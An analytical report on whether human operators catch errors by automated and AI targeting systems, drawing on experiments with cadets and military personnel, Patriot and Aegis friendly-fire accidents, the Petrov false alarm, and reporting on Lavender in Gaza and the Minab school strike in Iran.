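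Suppose the adviser does no better than a coin toss in some untested conditions, and the cadet can't tell from the screen which conditions apply. The cadet does best to follow the adviser unless there is at least a 40% chance that the conditions are untested, the point at which the adviser's average accuracy falls to 77%. Few operators would put the chance that high for a system that had just passed its trials. A cadet who reasons perfectly will therefore accept nearly all of the adviser's errors in those conditions.

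This policy would change if one kind of error were worse than the other, as it did in the threshold calculation. Neither error was worse in the aircraft task, so the task can't show whether cadets would require more evidence to accept "enemy" than to accept "friend".

The survey's description was misleading mainly because the words "under these conditions" implied that the system had been tested enough and in the relevant conditions. Neither survey included a briefing that named the tested conditions, so whether one would help is still a guess.

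### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied a much larger military sample for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system in military use and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their earlier project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler), describes an approach in which military participants assess intelligence about a target that comes from either an AI system or human analysts.

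*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that the personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the decision-support system. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias but strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

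Adding detail about the basis for a recommendation made the difference smaller. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated it, but the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, reports only a reduction. According to the abstract, the added explanation also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations. A reader's comment on Schneier's post says the addition was three items of source data with each scenario.

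Shereshevsky's study is the best evidence so far that military personnel do not simply approve whatever a targeting system proposes. The participants were soldiers, the screen resembled one in real use, and the sample was large. Shereshevsky notes that legal and ethical scholars have often assumed the opposite without testing it, but also that his result comes from a single study with clear limitations.

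The comparison is between recommendations from an AI and from a human analyst, not between right and wrong ones. Showing algorithm aversion in the strict sense requires knowing which strikes the personnel should have approved. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions wrong recommendations or reports how often participants caught them. Likewise, the finding of no automation bias means that participants did not defer more to the AI than to a human analyst, but they could have deferred too much to both.

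The participants' caution over collateral damage may also be reasonable. Suppose an officer thinks an AI system's target information is wrong slightly more often than a human analyst's. That small difference hardly matters if a mistake would kill nobody nearby, but it is a good reason to refuse if a mistake would kill a family in the next apartment. The officer would then treat the two sources more differently as the stakes rose, just as the participants did. This would count as aversion only if the officer were wrong about the error rates.

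An operator who approves fewer of a system's proposals will also approve fewer of its mistakes, including those caused by failures that testing did not show. This gives some protection, but only because the operator refuses more proposals of every kind, good ones included. The protection may shrink when an explanation makes the operator more willing to approve proposals. If the software and its explanation draw on the same out-of-date database entry, the explanation could restore an officer's confidence without exposing the fault.

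The number of targets can outweigh this protection too. Shereshevsky illustrates the speed of these systems by comparing 100 targets a year from a human-led process with 50 a day from an AI system, about 180 times as many. If officers approved the AI's proposals half as often as the human analysts', they would still approve about 90 times as many strikes. They could then make more mistakes in total, even with a much lower error rate per strike.

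### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets have little experience of command, so comparing them with experienced officers is useful. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most aged between 36 and 55. The survey used a conjoint design, in which each officer rated several descriptions whose features varied at random, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature mattered.

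Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled military technology used in a large war. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians it killed, the number of soldiers it saved and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled from 0 to 1.

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust most, and average trust fell to 0.47 when deaths were at their highest. It was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted a mixture of human and machine control (0.68) more than full autonomy (0.59), and full autonomy lowered their trust further when the technology carried out strikes. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, so here too an outside assurance affected confidence.

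Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers care about the right things when they have time to think, but the officers were rating their trust, not making decisions about targets. The Army targeter whom Manson described was also sceptical at first, but later clicked "accept" down the list.

Each description also gave the officers the technology's precision and results as facts, which an operator lacks during an unseen failure. One officer asked for "above 95 percent accuracy" before trusting a strike system with no human to hold accountable. In practice, that number would come from trials and might not hold in other conditions, as happened with the Air Force software when the sensor angle changed.

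The Australian Army Research Centre has published research on behaviour rather than attitudes. Researchers recorded what participants did in realistic simulations where they had to make moral choices about using lethal force with help from a decision-support system. The findings suggest that people may sometimes give the system's information no weight.

This would be a different problem from distrust. A distrustful operator considers the advice and rejects it, while an operator who is busy with the scene may never take it in. If operators don't take in the advice, its errors do no harm, but it doesn't help them either. An army that saw its operators ignoring a system's mistakes might wrongly conclude that the operators had detected those mistakes.

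### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured:

| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured | Was some advice wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Changes of answer after advice | Yes, about half |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Changes to a wrong answer | Yes, about half |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approval of strikes, by source | The abstract doesn't mention any |
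| Lushenko | Senior US officers | Stated trust | Participants received no advice |

The tasks also differed in how much evidence participants could check themselves. In the aircraft task, they could look at the wings and tail. An officer approving a strike based on someone else's intelligence may have nothing to check, and so has to rely on the source's reputation. That would explain why the source mattered little to the cadets but a great deal to the Israeli personnel. It also fits the effect of the added detail, which gave the Israeli participants something besides the source to judge.

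Refusing the system's advice also has different consequences in the two tasks. In the Israeli experiment, an officer who doubted the system could decline to approve the strike, which is the cautious choice when civilians are nearby. An air-defence operator has no such cautious choice, because rejecting a track's identification as hostile may save an airliner or let a missile through. The aversion that Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky found is therefore better evidence about officers who approve planned strikes than about Patriot crews.

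Together, the studies are fair evidence that military personnel can be wary of AI in targeting, at least when lives are at stake and they have time to consider each case. They are much weaker evidence of algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because none clearly shows people rejecting machine advice that was better than their own judgment.

### Whether anyone met an unseen failure

The aircraft task came closest to measuring whether operators catch failures that testing did not show. Participants were told that an adviser had passed extensive tests in the conditions of the task, and the adviser then made mistakes in those conditions. But the mistakes were random, so cadets had no pattern to notice, such as repeated errors on aircraft with one kind of tail.

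The mistakes also came far too often for anyone to experience a first failure after a long run of correct performance. Each participant received wrong advice in about four or five of the ten rounds. In the older experiments with gauges, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes of consistent automation, but the cadets typically finished the whole survey in 12 minutes.

A modest change would make the task a much closer test of whether operators catch failures that testing did not show. Cadets could receive an honest briefing on the test results of an adviser that really was accurate, then work with it for an hour. The adviser would then misidentify an aircraft with a feature that those tests had left out, while showing the same confidence as before. Each cadet could supply only one result, but 236 cadets would be enough to measure a detection rate near 50% to within about six percentage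 points.

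## Accidents and near-accidents in air and missile defence

Accident investigations can examine what the experiments could not, namely how trained crews with live weapons respond to failures that no experimenter arranged. They can't show how often crews catch these failures, because a board of inquiry meets when a missile has hit the wrong target but rarely when an operator has prevented this. They are better evidence of how a failure reaches a crew and what the crew could have known.

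### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area did not fire. Its computer had been running for about 100 hours without a restart, and over that time a rounding error had grown to a third of a second.

The size of the error follows from how the computer stored one number. Patriot counted time in tenths of a second since start-up, then multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, the digits of 0.1 never end, much as those of one-third never end in decimal. The computer kept 23 binary places and dropped the rest:

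0.1 × 2^23 = 838,860.8, which the computer cut to 838,860

Error per tenth of a second = 0.8 / 2^23 = 0.000000095 seconds

Tenths of a second in 100 hours = 3,600,000

Total error = 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. Once Patriot's radar had detected something, the software predicted where it would be next and searched a small window there. The clock error put the window in the wrong place, so the software found nothing in it. It therefore never showed the crew a target to engage, and watching the display more closely would not have helped.

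The General Accounting Office reported in 1992 that Army officials had assumed users did not run Patriot for eight hours or more at a stretch. After eight hours, the timing error is only about 0.03 seconds, but Israeli users had told the Army two weeks before the attack that accuracy was already falling by then. Engineers soon wrote a correction. On 21 February 1991, the Patriot project office warned users about very long run times without saying how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Jeffrey Ding writes in *Machine Failing* that specialists had not prioritised the upgrade because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long.

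The failure at Dhahran came from a fault that first appeared in conditions nobody had tried. By the day of the attack the fault was known, but crews had heard about it only in vague terms. An instruction to restart the computer every eight hours would have needed no new software and no judgment from the operators.

### Two jets and a missile that did not exist

Twelve years later, Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake and fired at aircraft that were no threat. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, so the battery's crew had reason to think it was heading for their radar. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

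The British inquiry, which Ding quotes, said the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives a time of under ten seconds. The two periods may start at different moments, such as the first detection and the final prompt to engage. Even a minute is little time to question a classification, particularly in a battery with poor links to other radars.

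Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The Tornado shootdown was probably one of these, since Hawley reports that Patriot was in automatic mode when it later shot down a US Navy F/A-18. If so, requiring human approval before firing did not prevent the deaths of the Tornado crew.

Operational tests had already shown this kind of fault, and Hawley found that neither the software upgrades nor the training had dealt with it properly. Ding quotes Paul Scharre as saying that testers had identified the specific risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that operator training left it out. The Tornado shootdown is therefore mainly a case of a fault that testers recorded but nobody passed on to the crews.

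The problems with friend-or-foe (IFF) replies that exercises had exposed are less clear-cut because, as Ding writes, operators and pilots knew about most of them. Pilots feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a US F-16 pilot responded to such a lock by firing at the battery, but nobody was hurt. Even a crew that knew IFF was unreliable could not tell from a missing reply whether a particular aircraft was friendly.

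After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left their batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but switched the launchers to standby, which stopped them from firing. About a week later, the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. According to Ding, Patriot radars that operated close together and followed the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks".

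The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. The pilot died. Hawley says the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

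In some accounts, including an earlier one by Hawley, the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In his later account, the launch crew shot at a false track and may not have known a jet was nearby. An operator who carefully checked the identity of every aircraft on the display could still have missed this error, because the false track did not correspond to any aircraft.

The ghost track is more likely than the Tornado's misclassification to have been a failure that testing had not shown, because it depended on several radars working close together, which a test of one battery would not reproduce. The crews had just learned that Patriot could be badly wrong, so this was not a first failure of the kind studied in the laboratory experiments. Their commanders had responded to the earlier failure with a safeguard that worked only if everyone remembered which mode the batteries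 were in.

### Whose trust was unwarranted

Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, suspected that the crews lacked vigilance and had an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his team spent much of 2004 reading inquiry files, interviewing staff and watching crews train. They concluded that the crews' failings began with decisions other people had made years earlier.

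According to Hawley, Patriot's designers expected operators to handle whatever the automation could not, but paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Over 25 years and many upgrades, the operator's job gradually changed from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Training still consisted largely of drills. Commanders judged crews by their performance in these drills, so the crews believed they were ready for combat.

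Hawley writes that Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 left the Army "very full of itself" about the system, and that the Army then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. In its air defence culture, crews were expected to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, though Hawley describes these as anecdotal.

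*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, diagnoses automation bias in the crews. The diagnosis fits the Army better by the standard of calibrated trust. The Army had test results showing misclassified tracks, while the crews had been told to trust the system and had heard stories of its success in the last war. Their trust was too high for Patriot's real reliability, but not clearly too high given what the Army had told them. Hawley partly agrees, since he says the crews did what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

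The Army also assumed that operators would compensate for the known errors in classifying tracks. Hawley says no test checked this assumption. Testers treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than part of the weapon's performance, and relied heavily on questionnaires. Operators who have never seen the system misclassify a jet can't usefully report on a questionnaire how well they would catch the error.

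This gap matters more for the role of operators than the crews' state of mind does. The Army was relying on operators to make up for a machine it knew to be unreliable, but nobody had tested how well they caught the machine's known errors, so their own reliability was unknown.

### Aegis and the crew that misread good data

Although Aegis and Patriot are similar, Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human, since the Navy puts several sailors on a single track. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and told crews to ask other units to look at any contact that did not reply. If time was short, however, crews had to assume that the contact was an enemy, which favoured firing.

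Crews can also misidentify a target when the system's data are correct. On 3 July 1988, three years before that manual, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them and took it for an F-14 fighter. They had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

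Ding describes two ways investigators have reconstructed the misreading. In one, an operator mistook the falling distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude. In the other, which draws on evidence gathered by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis changed the airliner's track number to match one that another ship had entered, then gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. A crew member who looked up the old number would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

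If Dotterway is right, the claim that the crew misread correct data is only partly fair. Every figure in the system was true, but the system did not alert the crew that a number they were using now meant something else. An operator could have caught this by noticing that the position was also wrong, but probably not while the ship was fighting speedboats.

The Navy's tests would have been little help in predicting how the crew would cope. A GAO report cited by Ding listed many limits on the tests, including a land-based test site that could not fire missiles. In trials at sea, threats came from a predictable area, and aircraft leaving the range alerted crews that an attack was about to begin. Crews could work out the direction, timing and type of threat in advance. Such trials could show how a crew handled an expected attack, but not whether it could recognise an airliner.

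The two services' records cannot show whether more human involvement makes a difference, because Patriot and Aegis faced different threats and air traffic, and nobody has published how many errors the Navy's extra sailors caught. The Vincennes case shows that human checks can also add errors, so a planner who counts only the machine errors that operators stop will overestimate how much the operators contribute.

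### USS Gettysburg and the faults nobody passed on

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Air Force Times reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

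Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the strike group with drones and cruise missiles that night. The jets appeared as unknown contacts in the Gettysburg's combat information centre. The crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles and believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two launches came within about a minute of each other.

Two systems that should have identified the jets had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the data link that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had gone down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had several intermittent faults, including out-of-date displays and replies that the system did not match to the right tracks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know that IFF was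 not working.

Not knowing this would have changed how even a careful crew interpreted a missing reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a working IFF system gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. A crew that initially thinks a contact is 90% likely to be friendly should lower that estimate to about 8% if it gets no reply. If the crew knows that IFF is down, the missing reply is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 90%.

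Other sources of information were also weak at the time. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes a change of watch in the information centre, reduced radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar fault on the early-warning aircraft overhead. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a joint exercise planned for ten days had lasted two. The ship's crew had not helped plan that night's strikes and did not properly understand when the jets would return.

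The crew had evidence that should have raised doubts. The investigation cited "multiple data points" indicating that the aircraft were friendly (Washington Times, 2025). One jet was on a refuelling mission, which TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes as relatively slow and predictable, and the cruiser had one of the most modern versions of Aegis. According to Task & Purpose, investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it.

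The errors continued after the launches. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The extra people the Navy puts around its weapons had the information by then but did not act on it quickly.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults. According to TWZ, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was not specific to cruisers but existed "across the board". The wording suggests that the Navy discovered the problem's full extent only after the shootdown, even though more than 30 of its warships had taken part in combat operations in the region. If earlier trials had not found it either, the general software fault was an unseen failure mode. On the Gettysburg, however, its symptoms had been visible for weeks, and the failure that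 night was that nobody had told the people on watch.

The Gettysburg had passed at least one relevant test. Liberty Nation's opinion article *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem* quotes a statement that the ship had intercepted a missile with its updated software earlier in 2024. An intercept shows that a ship can hit a target, but not that it will recognise a friendly jet when IFF is failing.

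Published summaries disagree about how much the equipment mattered. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, of cohesion and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and does not mention faulty equipment. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failures contributed, but also reports the IFF malfunction. The malfunction probably played some part, since the Navy rushed to correct its IFF software after the incident.

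### What let Petrov doubt

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system signalled that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, and then four more. He had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust. The developers had not anticipated these conditions, so Petrov probably caught a failure that testing had not shown.

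In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, although the missiles would still have been below their horizon. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. He also thought his civilian education had made him less inclined than his colleagues to simply follow procedure. Still, he put the odds that the alarm was false at only about even.

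Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm was that the reported attack made no military sense, so it did not look like a real one. The Patriot crew had no such clue, because a single anti-radiation missile heading for a radar is what a real attack looks like. If the satellites had reported hundreds of launches, Petrov's reasoning would have supported the alarm. Something similar happened in the United States in 1979, when training data in the warning computers produced reports of a major Soviet attack. Ding says the United States began retaliation measures.

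| Case | Time to act | Evidence that could expose the error | Where the failure came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | None, since the crew saw no target | None on the display | Untested run time, then a vague warning |
| Tornado, 2003 | Under ten seconds to one minute | Little beyond Patriot's own data | Known fault missing from training |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Probably seconds | Little, since the track was false | Probably untested radar conditions |
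| Vincennes, 1988 | About four minutes | Correct altitude data in Aegis | Crew error and a confusing display |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Two launches in about a minute | Flight plans, other ships and aircraft | Software fault, with symptoms that the watch had not heard about |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Size of the attack, later ground radar | Untested satellite conditions |

The Gettysburg's crew could have checked a flight plan and asked colleagues on other ships, and a slow jet approaching a carrier looks different from a cruise missile. But the crew expected missiles, whereas Petrov had a reason to expect that a real attack would look different from the one his system reported. Operators therefore need both access to other evidence and a reason to consult it before firing.

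Petrov's job also differed from a Patriot crew's. He reported to people who would decide what to do, and he could hope for confirmation from radar within minutes. A Patriot crew that waits for confirmation may be killed before getting it. Armies that cite Petrov as proof that people can catch machine errors should check whether their operators have the time and sources of information he had, as well as his temperament.

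### Crews, organisations and contractors

Psychological explanations of crew behaviour focus on the last few minutes. Congress and the Navy attributed the Vincennes shootdown partly to "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously reinterpret evidence to fit the event they expect. The Gettysburg's crew, who expected missiles and thought that IFF was working, fit this description well. But psychology can explain why a crew trusted a machine too much as easily as why it ignored one, and is much less useful for predicting which will happen.

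Organisational explanations look at how people and equipment work together. One of them, normal accident theory, is associated with the sociologist Charles Perrow and holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another too quickly for people to intervene. The F/A-18's loss fits the theory best, because it involved both an odd radar interaction and a safeguard that depended on an unusual combination of settings. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents.

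Researchers on high-reliability organisations reply that some groups manage dangerous technology very well because they learn from small failures and defer to whoever knows most. The Navy's aircraft carriers are one of their standard examples. The Gettysburg belonged to a carrier strike group, so its failure counts against treating that reputation as a guarantee. It is less of a problem for the theory, which would predict trouble when a ship spends little time with its group and its crew stops reporting faults.

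Ding argues that all of these explanations start too late, because accidents can begin with how the software is developed. American defence software has typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials write the requirements, contractors build to them and operators try the result near the end, when major changes are expensive. He argues that this process causes accidents by producing confusing displays, hiding problems that users would have noticed and leaving known problems unfixed. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage.

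The Aegis display on the USS Vincennes did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to work it out by comparing altitudes taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued for showing this on the display but lost. He recalls that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

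The missing indicator, however, would have helped under only one account of the accident. If a sailor confused distance with altitude, a clear "climbing" sign might have corrected the mistake. If the sailor had called up the wrong aircraft, the sign would have shown "descending" and made the error more convincing. Asking users earlier might also have exposed the problem with track numbers, but only if someone had tried the system with several ships entering the same aircraft into it.

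The Dhahran attack supports the theory less than Ding claims. Israeli users reported the problem and engineers corrected it, but the Army's practical advice to its own crews fell short. A clearer warning could have protected the barracks while the new software was on its way. This counts against Ding's claim that the Army could not have prevented the attack by improving its own organisation.

The theory is also hard to test by comparing cases. If nearly all American military software of the period came from the waterfall process, nearly every accident would involve software built that way, whether or not the process caused any of them. Ding includes one contrasting case, the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. He acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a mistake there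 could not have killed people the way a mistaken missile launch can.

Ding's theory does correct a bias in official inquiries. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times and never names RCA. Military officers usually run these inquiries, and Ding argues that they avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The short official summary of the Gettysburg investigation likewise mentions training and teamwork but not software. An army that judges its operators by such documents will blame them for some failures that originated with contractors.

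Crews, organisations and contractors can all contribute to the same accident, so choosing between the explanations matters mainly for deciding what to fix. Ding's remedy acts earliest on failures that testing did not show, because users who try a system during development may expose a problem while engineers can still remove it. But he concedes that users can't foresee every condition either. Some failures will still reach a crew, and the outcome will then depend on the crew's training, sources of information and willingness to report small faults.

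### What hindsight hides

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because it found that he had enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias. Evidence that a track was a friendly jet stands out once an investigator knows that it was one, but the director had to decide while a ballistic missile was apparently on its way, without knowing which details would later matter.

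Earlier warnings also look more accurate in hindsight. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. The paper deserves credit, but nobody goes back to check the warnings about systems that never had a serious accident. The GAO report on Aegis testing is stronger evidence in this respect because its interviews ended in March 1988, before the Vincennes fired, so the outcome could not have influenced what people said.

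The selection of cases is a separate problem, because investigators open files on the failures that crews miss and not on those they catch. Suppose that Patriot crews met 20 false identifications in a war and caught 18 of them. Investigators would open two files. They would open the same two files if the crews had met only two false identifications and missed both. The detection rate would be 90% in the first war and zero in the second, but the files would be the same.

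The often-quoted friendly-fire rate for Patriot has a similar weakness. Hawley gives 18%, or two of the 11 engagements by US units in 2003, and Ding gives 25% by also counting the F-16 incident. With only 11 engagements, the 95% confidence interval around 18% runs from about 2% to 52%. The rate also doesn't measure operator error, because it leaves out every engagement that an operator correctly refused. The other nine engagements were successful defences against ballistic missiles, so a crew that refused to trust the system at all would have saved two jets but let those missiles through.

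The near-accidents that become widely known are also unrepresentative, so they don't correct the bias in known accidents. Petrov became famous because he correctly judged that a warning of nuclear attack was false. In February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired at an American drone over the Red Sea, and a technical fault saved the drone, according to a report carried by Ubirata Online. The drone's survival is therefore not evidence that the operators caught their mistake. When the Gettysburg targeted a third Super Hornet, someone may have caught the error in time, or the crew may have had no chance to complete the engagement.

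Records of tests avoid part of this problem, because testers watch the crews whether or not anything goes wrong. In 2006, Hawley's team observed a trial of Patriot software that the Army had developed partly to correct the faults of 2003. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had not met their training goals beforehand, so well-prepared crews might have done better. But in 2017 Hawley was still reporting such incidents in tests of later upgrades, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations that they had never seen or trained for.

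## Reports on AI targeting in Gaza and the Iran war

The inquiries into the Patriot and Aegis accidents eventually published findings, but most of the evidence about the software that proposed targets in Gaza and Iran comes from journalists whose sources spoke anonymously. Their reports can show that a particular group of people missed an error, and sometimes how. The reports are less reliable on whether AI caused the error, because an official who describes a secret investigation chooses what to reveal and may want to protect a command or a contractor.

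### Lavender's known error rate

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, relays the magazine's finding that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp", despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

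The Israeli military denied this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules require analysts to verify each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible. Software that cross-references intelligence could also rank suspects, and a rule requiring independent checks does not prove that officers made them. But the testimony of six anonymous officers can't establish how common the 20-second check was. Israeli personnel in a recent experiment were also wary of AI recommendations, which is some evidence against the claim that officers approved them automatically. However, answering a survey is very different from reviewing a queue of names in wartime.

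According to +972, the 10% figure came from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen names, after which the army approved wider use. If so, the army found this failure in testing and accepted the error rate. If the rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed, and those who approved the system could have estimated that number beforehand.

The reported check, confirming that the target was male, was also poorly suited to catching the errors. It would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man whose name or phone records resembled a militant's. If nearly all the people wrongly listed were men, the check caught almost none of them, however attentive the officer was.

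The 10% error rate measured for Lavender can leave out some failures. If the people who checked the sample relied on the same intelligence files as Lavender, they would have scored a false entry in those files as correct.

### How a school remained a military target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other reports give totals of up to 175.

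There are few official findings. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the school strike and that it was a war crime. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike* reports that the mission concluded the failure to update the information on the school, and to confirm that it was a military target, went beyond negligence. The mission believed the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding.

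The Pentagon has said much less. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. His command began investigating in March, and officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for months. But according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it.

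The account of how the school became a target therefore comes mostly from anonymous officials, although satellite images support part of it. The building stood on land that had belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall cut it off from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

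In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that had no connection to MIDB, the main database used for targeting, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

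Before the war, the old entry went into Maven along with other possible targets. Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that the site came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

This was a data error that someone had found about seven years before the strike. The Government Accountability Office had also reported long-standing faults in the database in 2020, and some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s had been 10 or 20 years old. The outdated entry at Minab had been recorded as a fault, but that information never reached the people planning the strikes, much as Patriot crews had not heard about the misclassified tracks.

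### The checks that did not find it

Several people normally review a planned strike on a fixed site. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a human review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who notice an anomaly are supposed to send the site to be checked by software that compares satellite images over time. The former officials Albergotti interviewed did not know whether anyone had requested this check before the school strike.

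An optional process called target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command did the vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, said on the record that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

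The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists might have raised questions too. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. The anonymous officials said no one on these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not required but had become routine. The officials were unsure whether it would have been enough.

| Chance to catch the error | What it could have used | What reportedly happened |
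|---|---|---|
| Analyst's note, 2019 | Satellite images of the new walls | The note stayed in an unconnected tool |
| Reviews of the database entry | The note, newer images | Nobody updated the entry |
| Target vetting | The intelligence behind the entry | Unclear whether it took place |
| Civilian-harm review | A map of civilian life around the site | Did not take place |
| Last review before the strike | Recent images, public sources | Did not stop the strike |

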